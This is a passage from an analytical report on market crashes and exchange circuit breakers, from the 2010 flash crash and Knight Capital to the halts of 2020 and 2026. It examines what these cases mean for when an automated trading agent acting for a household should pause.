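The 9% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The firm had set the program to sell 9% of volume, so its share would have been near 9% whether it did no harm or a great deal. Share of volume also doesn't show how much a trader's net position changed. The seller wanted to sell 75,000 contracts without buying them back, while the high-frequency traders together never held more than a few thousand. FOW reported that the sale was the largest net change in any trader's E-Mini position that year.

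Still, the program was selling into an unusually fragile market. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said there was "no one culprit". *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes high volatility and a scarcity of buyers even before the program sent the markets "into shock". In 2015 the American authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in London. They charged him with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as though more people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the following year.

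The program probably triggered the crash, but it might have done little damage on a calmer day. Its design is easier to criticise than its size, because a limit on price or on how fast it could sell would have slowed it without anyone having to recognise that a crash had begun.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a large American broker and market maker that accounted for around 10% of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm's software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, while the market was behaving normally.

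The faulty program was an order router, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. It included a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares bought or sold and stopped the function when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

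In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code to them. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

The first signs were emails that an internal system began sending to staff at about 8:01 a.m. They mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

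When the market opened, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg, which now had no working counter, and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own, in another 74 companies, and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

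Knight's trading also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

When the market opened, senior staff could see the positions growing in an internal account. Knight had given this account a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Their risk-monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

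Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders then switched on Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

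This is the clearest of these cases for a kill switch. Knight didn't need to know about Power Peg to see that a router was sending orders nobody had asked for. Disconnecting the router would have delayed some customers' orders, though Knight could perhaps have sent them another way, and the firm would still have held whatever it had already bought. But each minute the router stayed connected added, on average, about $150 million to the unwanted positions.

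One of Knight's trading groups already used software that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. In October 2011, another group had mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight settled with the SEC for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under its rule on firms' access to markets.

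### 24 August 2015: halts in a linked market

On Monday 24 August 2015, after steep falls in foreign markets, American investors placed an unusual number of sell orders for the market's opening. Many of these seem to have come from stop-loss orders, which are simple automated instructions. A customer who holds a fund at $100 might ask the broker to sell if it falls to $95. When the price reaches $95, the instruction becomes an order to sell at any price, so if the next buyer offers $80, the customer gets $80.

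SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price. These figures come from an SEC research note summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. In a paper for the NYSE, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 657 securities that fell by more than 20% at some point that day. Of these, 320 were exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of ETFs.

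After the 2010 crash, American exchanges introduced a halt of at least five minutes for any single security whose price moves too far from its recent average. On a typical day in 2015 there were 39 of these halts, but on 24 August there were 1,278. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, while about 80% of such products had none.

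The halts fell mainly on funds that trade less. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that analysed 462 ETFs for the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), found at least one halt in 2% of the most heavily traded funds and in 23% of the least traded. One fund halted 11 times. (The SEC's covering memo states that 90 of the 462 funds had no halts, but Cornerstone's own figures make 90 the number that did.)

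A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns because market makers compare the two. If the fund trades at $95 and its shares are worth $100, a market maker can buy the fund, sell the shares and keep most of the difference. To do this, it needs a current price for the shares and a way to trade them. That morning some shares had halted, and the NYSE was late to open many others. By 9:40 almost half of its listed stocks had not begun normal trading. Market makers could not tell what many funds were worth, and if they bought one they might be unable to sell the underlying shares, so many stopped comparing prices.

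Some market makers' software stopped for a different reason. Wilson and colleagues thought it likely that fail-safes in these systems had treated extreme prices as data errors. A program that usually looks for gaps of a few hundredths of a percent may reasonably treat a 20% gap as an error. But many of the gaps were real, and market makers should have been trading to close them. Other systems reached the automatic risk limits required by the SEC's rules and could not send more orders until someone raised the limit by hand. Knight had failed to connect a limit like this to its router three years earlier.

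Some buyers also stayed away because they feared their trades would later be cancelled. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a market maker that buys 100 shares of a fund at $96.00 and sells them at $96.10, making $10. If the exchange cancels the purchase as an obvious error but lets the sale stand, and the fund has since risen to $103, the market maker has to buy 100 shares at the new price and loses $690. At 9:40, nobody knew that the exchanges would end up cancelling very few trades.

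More than 60% of the halts stopped prices from rising. Until 9:45 a typical large fund could fall 10% from its reference price before trading in it halted, but then the limit narrowed to 5% in either direction. A fund that had dropped from $100 to $90 could then rise only to about $94.50 before it halted again. One market maker described this as "elevator down" and "stairs up". BlackRock, in a paper excerpted by Hedge Fund Alpha, also complained that firms had to restart their pricing systems by hand after halts and had too few staff to do it.

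Three funds that track the S&P 500 hold nearly the same shares, but one traded very differently from the other two. SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed close to the futures price, with spreads about six times their normal width. BlackRock's iShares fund halted twice, and between those halts its spread reached more than 250 times the average. The value of the underlying shares can't explain this difference. The halts may have driven market makers away, but a shortage of market makers also causes halts, and the comparison doesn't show which caused the other.

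BlackRock and the NYSE, which both had interests to protect, disagreed about how much the late openings contributed to the disruption. BlackRock counted them among the main causes. Wilson and colleagues considered them a secondary factor at most, and pointed to a fund called QQQ. It traded well below the value of the shares it held until 9:37, even though all of those shares were listed on Nasdaq and opened on time at 9:30. This is good evidence that the late openings did not cause all of the disruption, but QQQ recovered within minutes, while some other funds took up to two hours.

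Neither side disputes that the late openings prevented a market-wide halt. The halt required a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index, but the official index showed a fall of only 5.2% because it used Friday's closing price, by then three days old, for any NYSE stock that had not yet opened there. Calculated from actual trades, the value of SPY's shares had fallen 8%. Clients may have been no worse off without the halt, since 15 minutes starting at 9:35 would have covered the whole of SPY's rebound.

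Most of the halts came before 10:00, which supports Betterment's case for its usual half-hour wait.

### Forced selling in October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, after American stock exchanges had closed for the weekend, the United States government announced large new tariffs on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many separate exchanges, and no rule halts trading on all of them at once. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates the start of the crash to 20:50 UTC (4:50 p.m. in New York). Within 24 hours, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). That was the largest amount on record. The figure includes money traders had borrowed to build the positions, so their own money at stake was much smaller.

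Most of this trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 as collateral and takes a $10,000 position that gains when bitcoin rises. A fall of 10% would use up the whole $1,000. The exchange's software therefore closes the position earlier, perhaps after a fall of 9%. This forced sale, called a liquidation, can lower the price further and trigger the liquidation of other traders' positions.

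If the price jumps from 9% down to 12% down before the exchange can sell, the trader has lost $1,200 and somebody else has to cover $200 of it. Exchanges keep insurance funds for this. On 10 October those funds ran out, and several exchanges turned to a last resort called auto-deleveraging (Chitra, 2025, *Autodeleveraging*). The software closes the positions of traders who are making money on the other side of the market to cover the shortfall. Nearly all exchanges choose these traders with a formula that multiplies profit by leverage, which is the size of the position relative to the collateral.

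Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes its trading records, is the best-documented case. By Chitra's count, its software closed about $2.1 billion of profitable positions in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) places the most concentrated closures between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. In the first of three waves it examined, the closures were mainly in minor tokens. By the third, they had reached bitcoin and ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies.

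A forced closure can hurt even a trader who keeps the profit made so far. Someone who owns $10,000 of bitcoin elsewhere might hold an equal position on Hyperliquid that gains when bitcoin falls, so that the two cancel out. If the exchange closes that position without asking halfway through a crash, the trader has no time to replace the hedge and is exposed to the rest of the fall.

Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid closed roughly $650 million more in positions than it needed to, which cost profitable traders between $45 million and $51.7 million. He works for Gauntlet, a firm that models risk for crypto businesses, and his paper proposes better formulas. His benchmark also uses the crash's total losses, which an exchange could not have known during the crash. Even so, an excess of almost a third is large. Hyperliquid had lost nearly half of its open positions by the end of November, while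 Binance, the largest crypto exchange, had recovered. Some traders blamed the forced closures, but traders could have left for other reasons.

It is harder to say what happened at Binance. Chitra's comparison suggests that Binance overused auto-deleveraging far more than Hyperliquid did. But *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance no longer publishes data on individual liquidations, so outside researchers have to infer them from other figures.

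An exchange might have stopped the forced selling and waited for buyers, but the losing positions would have stayed open, and the shortfall would have grown if prices had kept falling elsewhere. A traditional clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers of futures, can take time to divide losses among its members and settle disputes in court. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that this is often impossible where traders hold their own crypto assets, so the rules have to restore the exchange's finances immediately. This urgency explains why the software kept acting, but not why it closed as much as it did.

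### Where the cases point in opposite directions

In most of these failures, a program relied on a number that no longer meant what the program's designers had assumed. The 2010 program treated trading volume as a sign that there were buyers. Knight's router no longer received the count it used to determine that an order was complete. In 2015, the market-wide trigger used old prices, and market makers' software treated real prices as false. A general instruction to stop when something looks wrong would have helped in the first two cases but contributed to the problem in 2015.

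The hardest conflict in the evidence is between Knight's case and the events of 24 August 2015. Knight needed an automatic limit to cut off its orders, but on 24 August limits and fail-safes cut off firms whose orders the market badly needed. The cases differ in what other people lost when the program stopped. Nobody depended on Knight's accidental orders, while anyone selling a fund on 24 August depended on a market maker to buy it. An agent that manages one household's savings mostly accepts prices that others offer, so pausing it does very little harm to other investors. The main question is how much the pause harms its own user.

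The evidence on halts also conflicts. Prices recovered after a single five-second halt in the E-Mini in 2010, while the hundreds of longer halts in 2015 seem to have slowed the recovery. The difference may be due to how long the halts lasted or where they happened. Much of the market uses the E-Mini as a reference price for American shares, so the 2010 halt paused that reference for everyone at once. The 2015 halts, like the NYSE's slowdowns in 2010, interrupted some parts of a linked market while the rest kept trading. Two events are too few to tell whether length or location mattered more.

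The October 2025 crash showed that pausing doesn't fully protect an agent trading with borrowed money. Even if the agent stops sending orders, the exchange can still close its positions, including profitable ones. To be safe while stopped, the agent would have to borrow less before trouble starts.

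## How exchange circuit breakers work and whether they help

On 24 August 2015 exchanges halted individual securities while the rest of the market kept trading. American exchanges also have a circuit breaker that stops the whole market. They introduced it in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% in one day. It halted trading on one day in October 1997 and on four days in March 2020. Most of the evidence on whether it works comes from the 2020 halts.

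### The market-wide rule step by step

The market-wide circuit breaker has three trigger levels, set 7%, 13% and 20% below the S&P 500's close on the previous trading day. A data system that the exchanges share calculates these levels before the market opens and receives a new index value every second from 9:30 a.m. When the index falls to one of the levels, the system alerts the exchanges, and they halt trading in every listed share. The fullest account is the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA wrote at the SEC's request, with advisers from large trading firms.

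Suppose the index closed at 5,000 yesterday. Today's levels are then:

| Fall from yesterday's close | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 4,350 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,000 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday and falls to 4,650 at 11:00 today, trading stops until 11:15. If it then climbs to 4,800 and slips back to 4,650 at noon, trading continues, because the 7% and 13% thresholds can each halt the market only once a day. A fall to 4,350 at 2:00 would stop trading for another 15 minutes. The same fall at 3:30 would not, presumably because a halt that late would leave little time to reopen before the 4:00 close. If the index ends the day at 4,400, it can fall another 7% tomorrow, to 4,092, before trading stops.

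When the stock exchanges halt trading, the options exchanges do too, and CME halts trading in stock index futures. In March 2020, CME's staff halted futures trading by hand when they heard the announcement on a conference call. This took them about a minute each time, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

During a halt, exchanges generally accept new orders and cancellations but do not match buyers with sellers. The exchange that lists a stock then holds a reopening auction, which finds a single price that fills as many of the waiting orders as possible. Connault (2020), writing for the exchange operator IEX, examined orders for the fund QQQ just before it reopened on 9 March 2020. The highest bid was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. In normal trading, the two would match at once. Buyers of about 25,000 shares were willing to pay more than $193, and sellers of about 25,000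 would accept less, so a price near $193 suited all of them.

Other exchanges wait for the primary exchange to reopen a stock before they trade it again, so 15 minutes is a minimum. Some exchanges cancel orders placed before the halt or keep them in a queue, depending on the trading firm's settings, so an agent has to check which of its orders still exist.

### Price bands for single securities

American exchanges also limit how fast the price of a single security can move. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the European Union's markets regulator, describes the rule. Exchanges set limits above and below the security's average price over the previous five minutes. The limits are 5%, 10% or 20% away from that average for most securities and wider for very cheap ones. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, they can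 trade between $95 and $105. If the best quotes stay outside those limits for 15 seconds, trading in the shares halts for five minutes.

The bands used to be twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day, which slowed the recovery of some funds on 24 August 2015. The exchanges removed the double width at the opening in February 2020, two weeks before the first market-wide halt.

A band follows the price, so it catches sudden jumps but misses slow declines. A stock that loses 1% every five minutes never leaves a 5% band, yet it would lose more than a fifth of its value in two hours. The market-wide rule uses the previous day's close as a fixed reference price, so it would eventually catch a slow decline in the whole index. Guillaumie and colleagues note that a moving reference usually catches abrupt reactions, technical faults and mistyped orders, while a fixed one responds to changes that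 build up over the day. An agent with only one kind of trigger will miss some of the conditions it should stop for.

### How the exchanges chose 7%

The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times, mostly in response to the most recent crisis. In 1988 they set the thresholds at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, which were then about 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but by that October a fall of 350 points was only 4.5%.

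On 27 October 1997 the Dow had fallen 350 points, or 4.5%, by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The SEC's staff found that the index had fallen that far, 4.5%, on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence that buyers had been running out.

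The exchanges responded by raising the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% without triggering a halt, so in 2012 the exchanges lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%. They based these changes on only two events, a needless halt in 1997 and the lack of a halt in 2010, and whoever sets a threshold for an agent may have even fewer to go on. The 1997 episode also shows why a trigger set in fixed points or dollars needs regular revision.

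### The four halts of March 2020

All four halts came at the 7% level, as the coronavirus spread and governments shut down parts of the economy.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

After the halts, the index still fell by more than 7% on all four days, so they did not stop the declines. But the MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. It compared the four days with a quiet period, January 2020, and a volatile one, the other trading days between 24 February and 1 May. It mainly measured how far the midpoint between the best bid and ask prices jumped from one second to the next. These jumps were larger than usual early on the halt days but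 shrank soon after trading resumed.

How much they shrank is less clear. The report concludes that the later volatility was close to January's level, but its analysis found this only for exchange-traded products, and found that the median for all securities was close to that of other volatile days.

The reopenings went well. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January, so buyers and sellers came back.

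However, the comparison does not show what would have happened without a halt. Volatility is often highest in the first few minutes of the trading day and then declines, and three of the four halts came in the first six minutes. Trading will usually be calmer after a halt that starts at the most volatile moment, whether or not the halt helps. The exchanges were also assessing their own rule.

The midday halt of 18 March is the most informative because the market had been open for hours. Shortly before it, the number of shares available at the best prices was similar to January's level in most groups of securities. The SEC staff's 1997 standard was that a halt should prevent buyers from running out. By that standard, it is not obvious that the market needed one. A pause rule like Betterment's, which is based on spreads and order books as well as prices, might not have stopped trading then.

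*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that after trading halts, on average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The study used detailed records of trades and quotes for stocks near the cutoff for membership of the S&P 500. The smallest stocks in the index and the largest outside it reacted in much the same way, which suggests that index funds did not distort the results. But both groups halted at the same time, so comparing them cannot show what effect the halts had. The study also found that firms were more reluctant to offer to trade after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single stock.

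*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change after an event with the change over the same period in a group that the event did not affect. If spreads widened by five cents after a halt but would have widened by three cents anyway, the estimated effect is two cents. The choice of comparison matters a great deal because the halts affected every American stock. The study found that volatility and spreads increased immediately after the market reopened. Trading volume also rose, particularly purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, and the study nevertheless concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

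These results are compatible if trading conditions are poor just after a restart and improve later. The end of a halt may therefore be one of the more expensive times for an agent to send waiting orders.

### When the trigger uses old prices

On 9 March 2020 the halt came four minutes late because the official S&P 500 index was still using Friday's closing prices for many NYSE stocks. The same problem explains why there was no halt in August 2015. Connault found that the index fund SPY had been down more than 7% since about 9:10, but the official index showed a fall of only 3.6% just after the market opened and didn't reach 7% until 9:34:13. An index calculated from current values would have triggered the halt at 9:30:01.

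After August 2015, the index provider began using trades from all exchanges, which probably shortened the delay in 2020 but did not remove it.

On several nights in March 2020, futures fell to CME's 5% limit on declines outside stock market hours. They remained officially open but could not trade any lower. SPY kept falling, and the two differed by more than 2% at times. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a proposal from a large market maker, says that pricing software could not easily detect that the futures price had become unreliable. An agent watching that feed would have seen a steady price while the market fell. CME widened the limit to 7% in October 2020. It now also reopens futures five minutes before stocks after a halt, so that stock traders have a current price.

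Optiver also thought that the halt one second after the opening on 16 March was unnecessary, since the opening auction had just set fresh prices. It suggested measuring falls from the day's opening level, with halts at perhaps 4%, 8% and 12%. The MWCB Working Group preferred to keep a rule that traders already knew, and it did not want to leave the market unprotected in its most volatile minutes. Optiver's version would exclude overnight losses. That would suit market makers, but an investor who held shares overnight would probably count those losses too.

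### Evidence from European halts

Guillaumie and colleagues studied far more halts than the four in March 2020. Their database covers single-instrument circuit breakers triggered between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments on EU exchanges. Prices were significantly less volatile after the halts, and the halts did not make it harder for the market to find a new price. Bid-ask spreads widened, as they did in the American difference-in-differences study, so the halts seem to have reduced liquidity somewhat as well as volatility.

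The study also looked at shares that trade on more than one exchange. When the main exchange halted, trading was still allowed on the smaller ones, but it shrank drastically as investors waited for the main exchange's auction to set a price. The study calls this a "hidden" circuit breaker. In the flash crash of 2010, by contrast, orders for Procter & Gamble moved to other exchanges when the NYSE slowed trading. This may be because the orders in 2010 came largely from programs that looked for any available buyer, while many of the European investors in 2016 chose to wait.

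The study distinguishes between price movements caused by new information about a company or the economy and those caused by somebody needing cash quickly or by sellers reacting to one another. A halt can help with the second kind because it gives better-informed buyers time to notice that a price is too low. If prices are moving on real news, a halt mostly delays the adjustment, and prices may jump when the market reopens.

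### Can a threshold attract prices?

Traders know the thresholds in advance, which may change how they behave as prices approach them. The finance scholar Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument in 1994. Suppose someone has to sell shares today to pay for a house. The market is down 6.5%, and she would rather wait for a better price. But a halt at 7% might prevent her from selling at all, so she has a reason to sell now. When enough people reason this way, their sales push the market down to the 7% threshold, which is known as the magnet effect.

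Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing later developed a mathematical model in which borrowing adds to the effect. An investor who bought shares with borrowed money cannot reduce the position while the market is closed, however bad the news becomes, so it is safer to sell before the closure. The buyers are more pessimistic investors who will pay less, so prices fall faster and become more volatile near the threshold. Both arguments imply that the effect is small if the stop is short and large if the market might close for the day.

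The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March and 12.18% on 16 March, but turned back before reaching the 7% and 13% halt thresholds, respectively. The group also argued that because the index kept falling after the 7% halts, the market had been heading for a price unrelated to the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to sell.

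This evidence is weaker than it appears. On 9 and 16 March, prices opened down about 7% or more, so traders had almost no time to anticipate the threshold. On 12 March, trading halted less than six minutes after the opening, following heavy overnight selling. Only on 18 March did prices approach the threshold gradually, over about two hours. The continued falls do not rule out a magnet effect either, because the theory concerns how fast prices reach the threshold, not where they go afterwards. The data make a large effect in the United States unlikely, but they amount to little more than one test.

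### China's rule of January 2016

China's experience was much worse. Its rule took effect on 1 January 2016 and applied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the rest of the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%, triggering a halt. Soon after trading resumed, the loss reached 7% and the market closed. The same sequence closed the market on 7 January less than half an hour after it opened, and the regulator suspended the rule that night.

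Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that investors may have rushed to sell because they feared being locked in. But they also note that the market was already under stress when the rule began. Prices might have fallen 7% on both days even without the rule.

The distance between the two thresholds probably mattered. China's were set at falls of 5% and 7%, so after the first halt the index needed to fall only another 2.1% to close the market. The first two American thresholds are 7% and 13%, so the index has to fall another 6.5% after the first halt to reach the second. After the first halt in China, investors could see that the second was close.

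The second halt also kept investors from trading for much longer in China. After a 13% fall, American investors wait another 15 minutes, but after a 7% fall, Chinese investors could not sell until the next day. US markets had also used some form of circuit breaker for more than 30 years by March 2020, whereas Chinese investors first encountered theirs during a sell-off.

The American halt of October 1997 supports this explanation. The second threshold was only another 2.7% below the first, and reaching it late in the afternoon closed the market. As in China, prices fell quickly from one threshold to the other. According to the MWCB Working Group, the accepted view afterwards was that the close thresholds and the threat of closure might have added to the selling. In both cases the rapid fall came with close thresholds and a long second stop, though neither case had a control group.

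### Seoul, São Paulo and New York in 2026

South Korea's circuit breaker was triggered far more often in 2026. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), if the KOSPI, the main Korean index, falls 8% for more than a minute, trading stops for 20 minutes and resumes with a 10-minute auction. A 15% fall has the same result, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. After a first halt at 8%, the KOSPI has to fall another 7.6% from there to reach the second level.

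The exchange halted trading three times in June. On 8 June the KOSPI fell more than 8% shortly after the opening, after heavy losses in American chip stocks, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). On 23 June it fell by nearly 10% at one point. A second market-wide halt that day would have required a 15% fall, although The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* reported two halts. The third halt came at about 12:10 p.m. on 26 June, as investors sold shares in large technology companies.

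Four more halts followed in July. CNA's *South Korea's KOSPI tumbles 8%, triggering circuit breakers for sixth time* (2026) reported that doubts about the profits from artificial intelligence preceded the halt of 7 July. The halt of 13 July came after the United States and Iran had exchanged strikes, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The exchange halted trading again on 28 and 29 July. These halts show that a market can routinely reach a threshold meant for emergencies. By comparison, the S&P 500 fell 7% or more during the day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021. The repeated halts do not prove that the rule failed, since a 20-minute stop cannot change what investors think AI companies are worth.

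Korea has a milder measure, called a "sidecar", that applies only to automated orders. It suspends program trading, in which software buys or sells many shares together, for five minutes when stock index futures move by 5% and stay there for a minute. It blocks only orders in the direction of the move, and individual investors can keep trading. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports 49 activations on the main market by 23 September, compared with 26 in all of 2008.

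Critics quoted in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) think the sidecar has its own magnet effect, because investors rush to place orders before it starts. They also think orders pile up during the five minutes it lasts. On two days in late July, the sidecar took effect but prices kept falling until the whole market halted. Most activations did not lead to a full halt, but this doesn't show that the sidecar works, because it also activates when prices rise. The United States abandoned its own sidecar in 1999 after the SEC found that such halts could make it harder for the market to find the right price. Anyone who proposes halts aimed specifically at AI trading will have to address this evidence.

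An election result in Brazil sent the main index down 10% on 26 October, and the exchange stopped trading for 30 minutes, according to Santos (2026) in *Brazil Stocks Halted After Lula Win*. EconoTimes' *Brazil's Ibovespa Falls 17.34% Intraday After Lula Wins Runoff* (2026) reports that the index fell much further after trading resumed. The result had changed investors' view of Brazilian companies, and a 30-minute halt would not reverse that.

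On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 4.4% (The Daily News, *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling*, 2026), less than the 7% needed to trigger the first market-wide halt. It almost certainly did not reach 7% earlier in the day either, because it would have had to recover more than a third of that loss by the close, and a market-wide halt would have dominated the headlines. Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, linked the fall to worries about what the Democrats' election victories would mean for AI and new data centres.

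Seoul opened about three hours after New York closed. By 9:03 a.m. on 6 November the KOSPI was down more than 8%, and the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes. It was the tenth halt of the year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The same news had not halted trading in New York, so an agent that stops only when an exchange does would have continued through one of the worst American trading days in years.

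### What a single agent can borrow

A public trigger is the easiest feature to copy. Anyone can calculate before the market opens that trading will halt at 4,650, whereas Betterment's clients had no way to predict its pause in 2016. Publishing the trigger could create a small magnet effect among the agent's own users. If a client knows that the agent will stop selling once the market is down 7%, he may tell it to sell at 6%. One household's order will not move the market, but the client may still regret a hasty sale. The theory and China's experience both suggest keeping the pause short and avoiding a second, much longer one close behind it.

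The agent's operator can also fix the length of the pause in advance. On 18 March 2020 the exchanges announced that trading would reopen at 1:11:17 p.m. The right length depends on what has to happen during the pause. Exchanges shortened their halts in 1996 because better technology let them handle large order imbalances faster. Connault points out that computers do not need 15 minutes to run an auction, so a halt that long is for people. Ten minutes may be enough for an engineer to check a price feed, but an agent that needs a decision from a sleeping client may have to wait until morning.

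An orderly restart is harder for an agent to copy, because an exchange can gather everybody's orders and find one price for them, while an agent has only its own client's orders and has to accept market prices. The agent can still wait for spreads to narrow and avoid sending all its orders at once. Its operator can also rehearse the restart. The MWCB Working Group recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one test a year, in which they receive the halt messages and then send orders as usual.

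A market-wide halt stops everyone together, which a single agent cannot do. During the halt, no other investor can sell the same share first, and buyers have time to organise before the next trade. The European study found that investors elsewhere also wait when the main exchange stops. When one household's agent pauses, the rest of the market keeps trading. Even if the March 2020 halts did calm the market, that would not justify a pause by an agent acting alone. Such a pause has to spare the agent's own client something, such as paying a wide spread or trading on a false price.

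## How an agent can tell that conditions are abnormal

To protect its client from a wide spread or a false price, an agent, or software that monitors it, has to detect abnormal conditions as they happen. This takes three separate checks. The first is whether the inputs are unlike the data that developers used to build and test the agent. The second is whether the process behind the inputs has changed, so that yesterday's averages no longer describe today. The third is whether the agent's actions still have their expected effects. For example, an order to sell 100 shares should leave 100 fewer shares in the account.

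An agent's inputs, the market and the agent's own behavior can each become abnormal alone. A mistyped price is an unusual input, but the market behind it hasn't changed. If a fund's usual spread goes from four cents to five, no single reading looks strange, yet trading costs 25% more. When Knight Capital's router malfunctioned in 2012, the market data were normal, but the router sent orders its designers hadn't intended.

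### Why a large price fall is a poor signal

A fall in price is the easiest trigger to write, but an agent can't tell from it whether trading has become expensive or whether the data are wrong. An agent waiting for a price fall would also have missed the early signs of trouble in the market for American government bonds, called Treasuries, in early March 2020. Dobrev and Meldrum (2020), in *What Do Quoted Spreads Tell Us About Machine Trading*, a Federal Reserve note, describe how investors sold large amounts of Treasuries to dealers, the firms that quote prices to them. Prices still rose substantially through the first week of March before falling. By the middle of the month, the dealers had run short of capacity to buy more, and some clients reportedly struggled to get a quote.

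By contrast, the price of oil futures that spring was highly abnormal, briefly falling below zero, but the spread stayed fairly stable apart from a couple of very short spikes. An agent might still have had a good reason to stop, for instance if its developers had assumed that prices are always positive, but that reason would have been a fault in the agent rather than a shortage of buyers.

A trigger based on price can't take effect until the price has moved. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a market crash with trading agents built on language models. Price-triggered pauses took effect twice in each run, but 400 agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

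### Spreads, depth and failed orders

Betterment's staff watched spreads and order books in 2016, and the Treasury data show why these are more informative. Dobrev and Meldrum compared trading in the ten-year Treasury on 21 February 2020, a fairly typical day, with trading on 13 March. In February the spread moved between two values one tick apart, while in March it swung between one tick and more than ten. A tick, the smallest step in price, is about 1.6 cents per $100 of these bonds, so on $100,000 of bonds a one-tick spread is worth about $16 and a ten-tick spread about $156.

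Depth is the amount that traders offer to buy or sell at or near the best prices. On the February day, the trades in each millisecond almost always added up to less than the available depth. On 13 March, some bursts of trading used up all the depth, and the next trades went through at much worse prices until new offers arrived.

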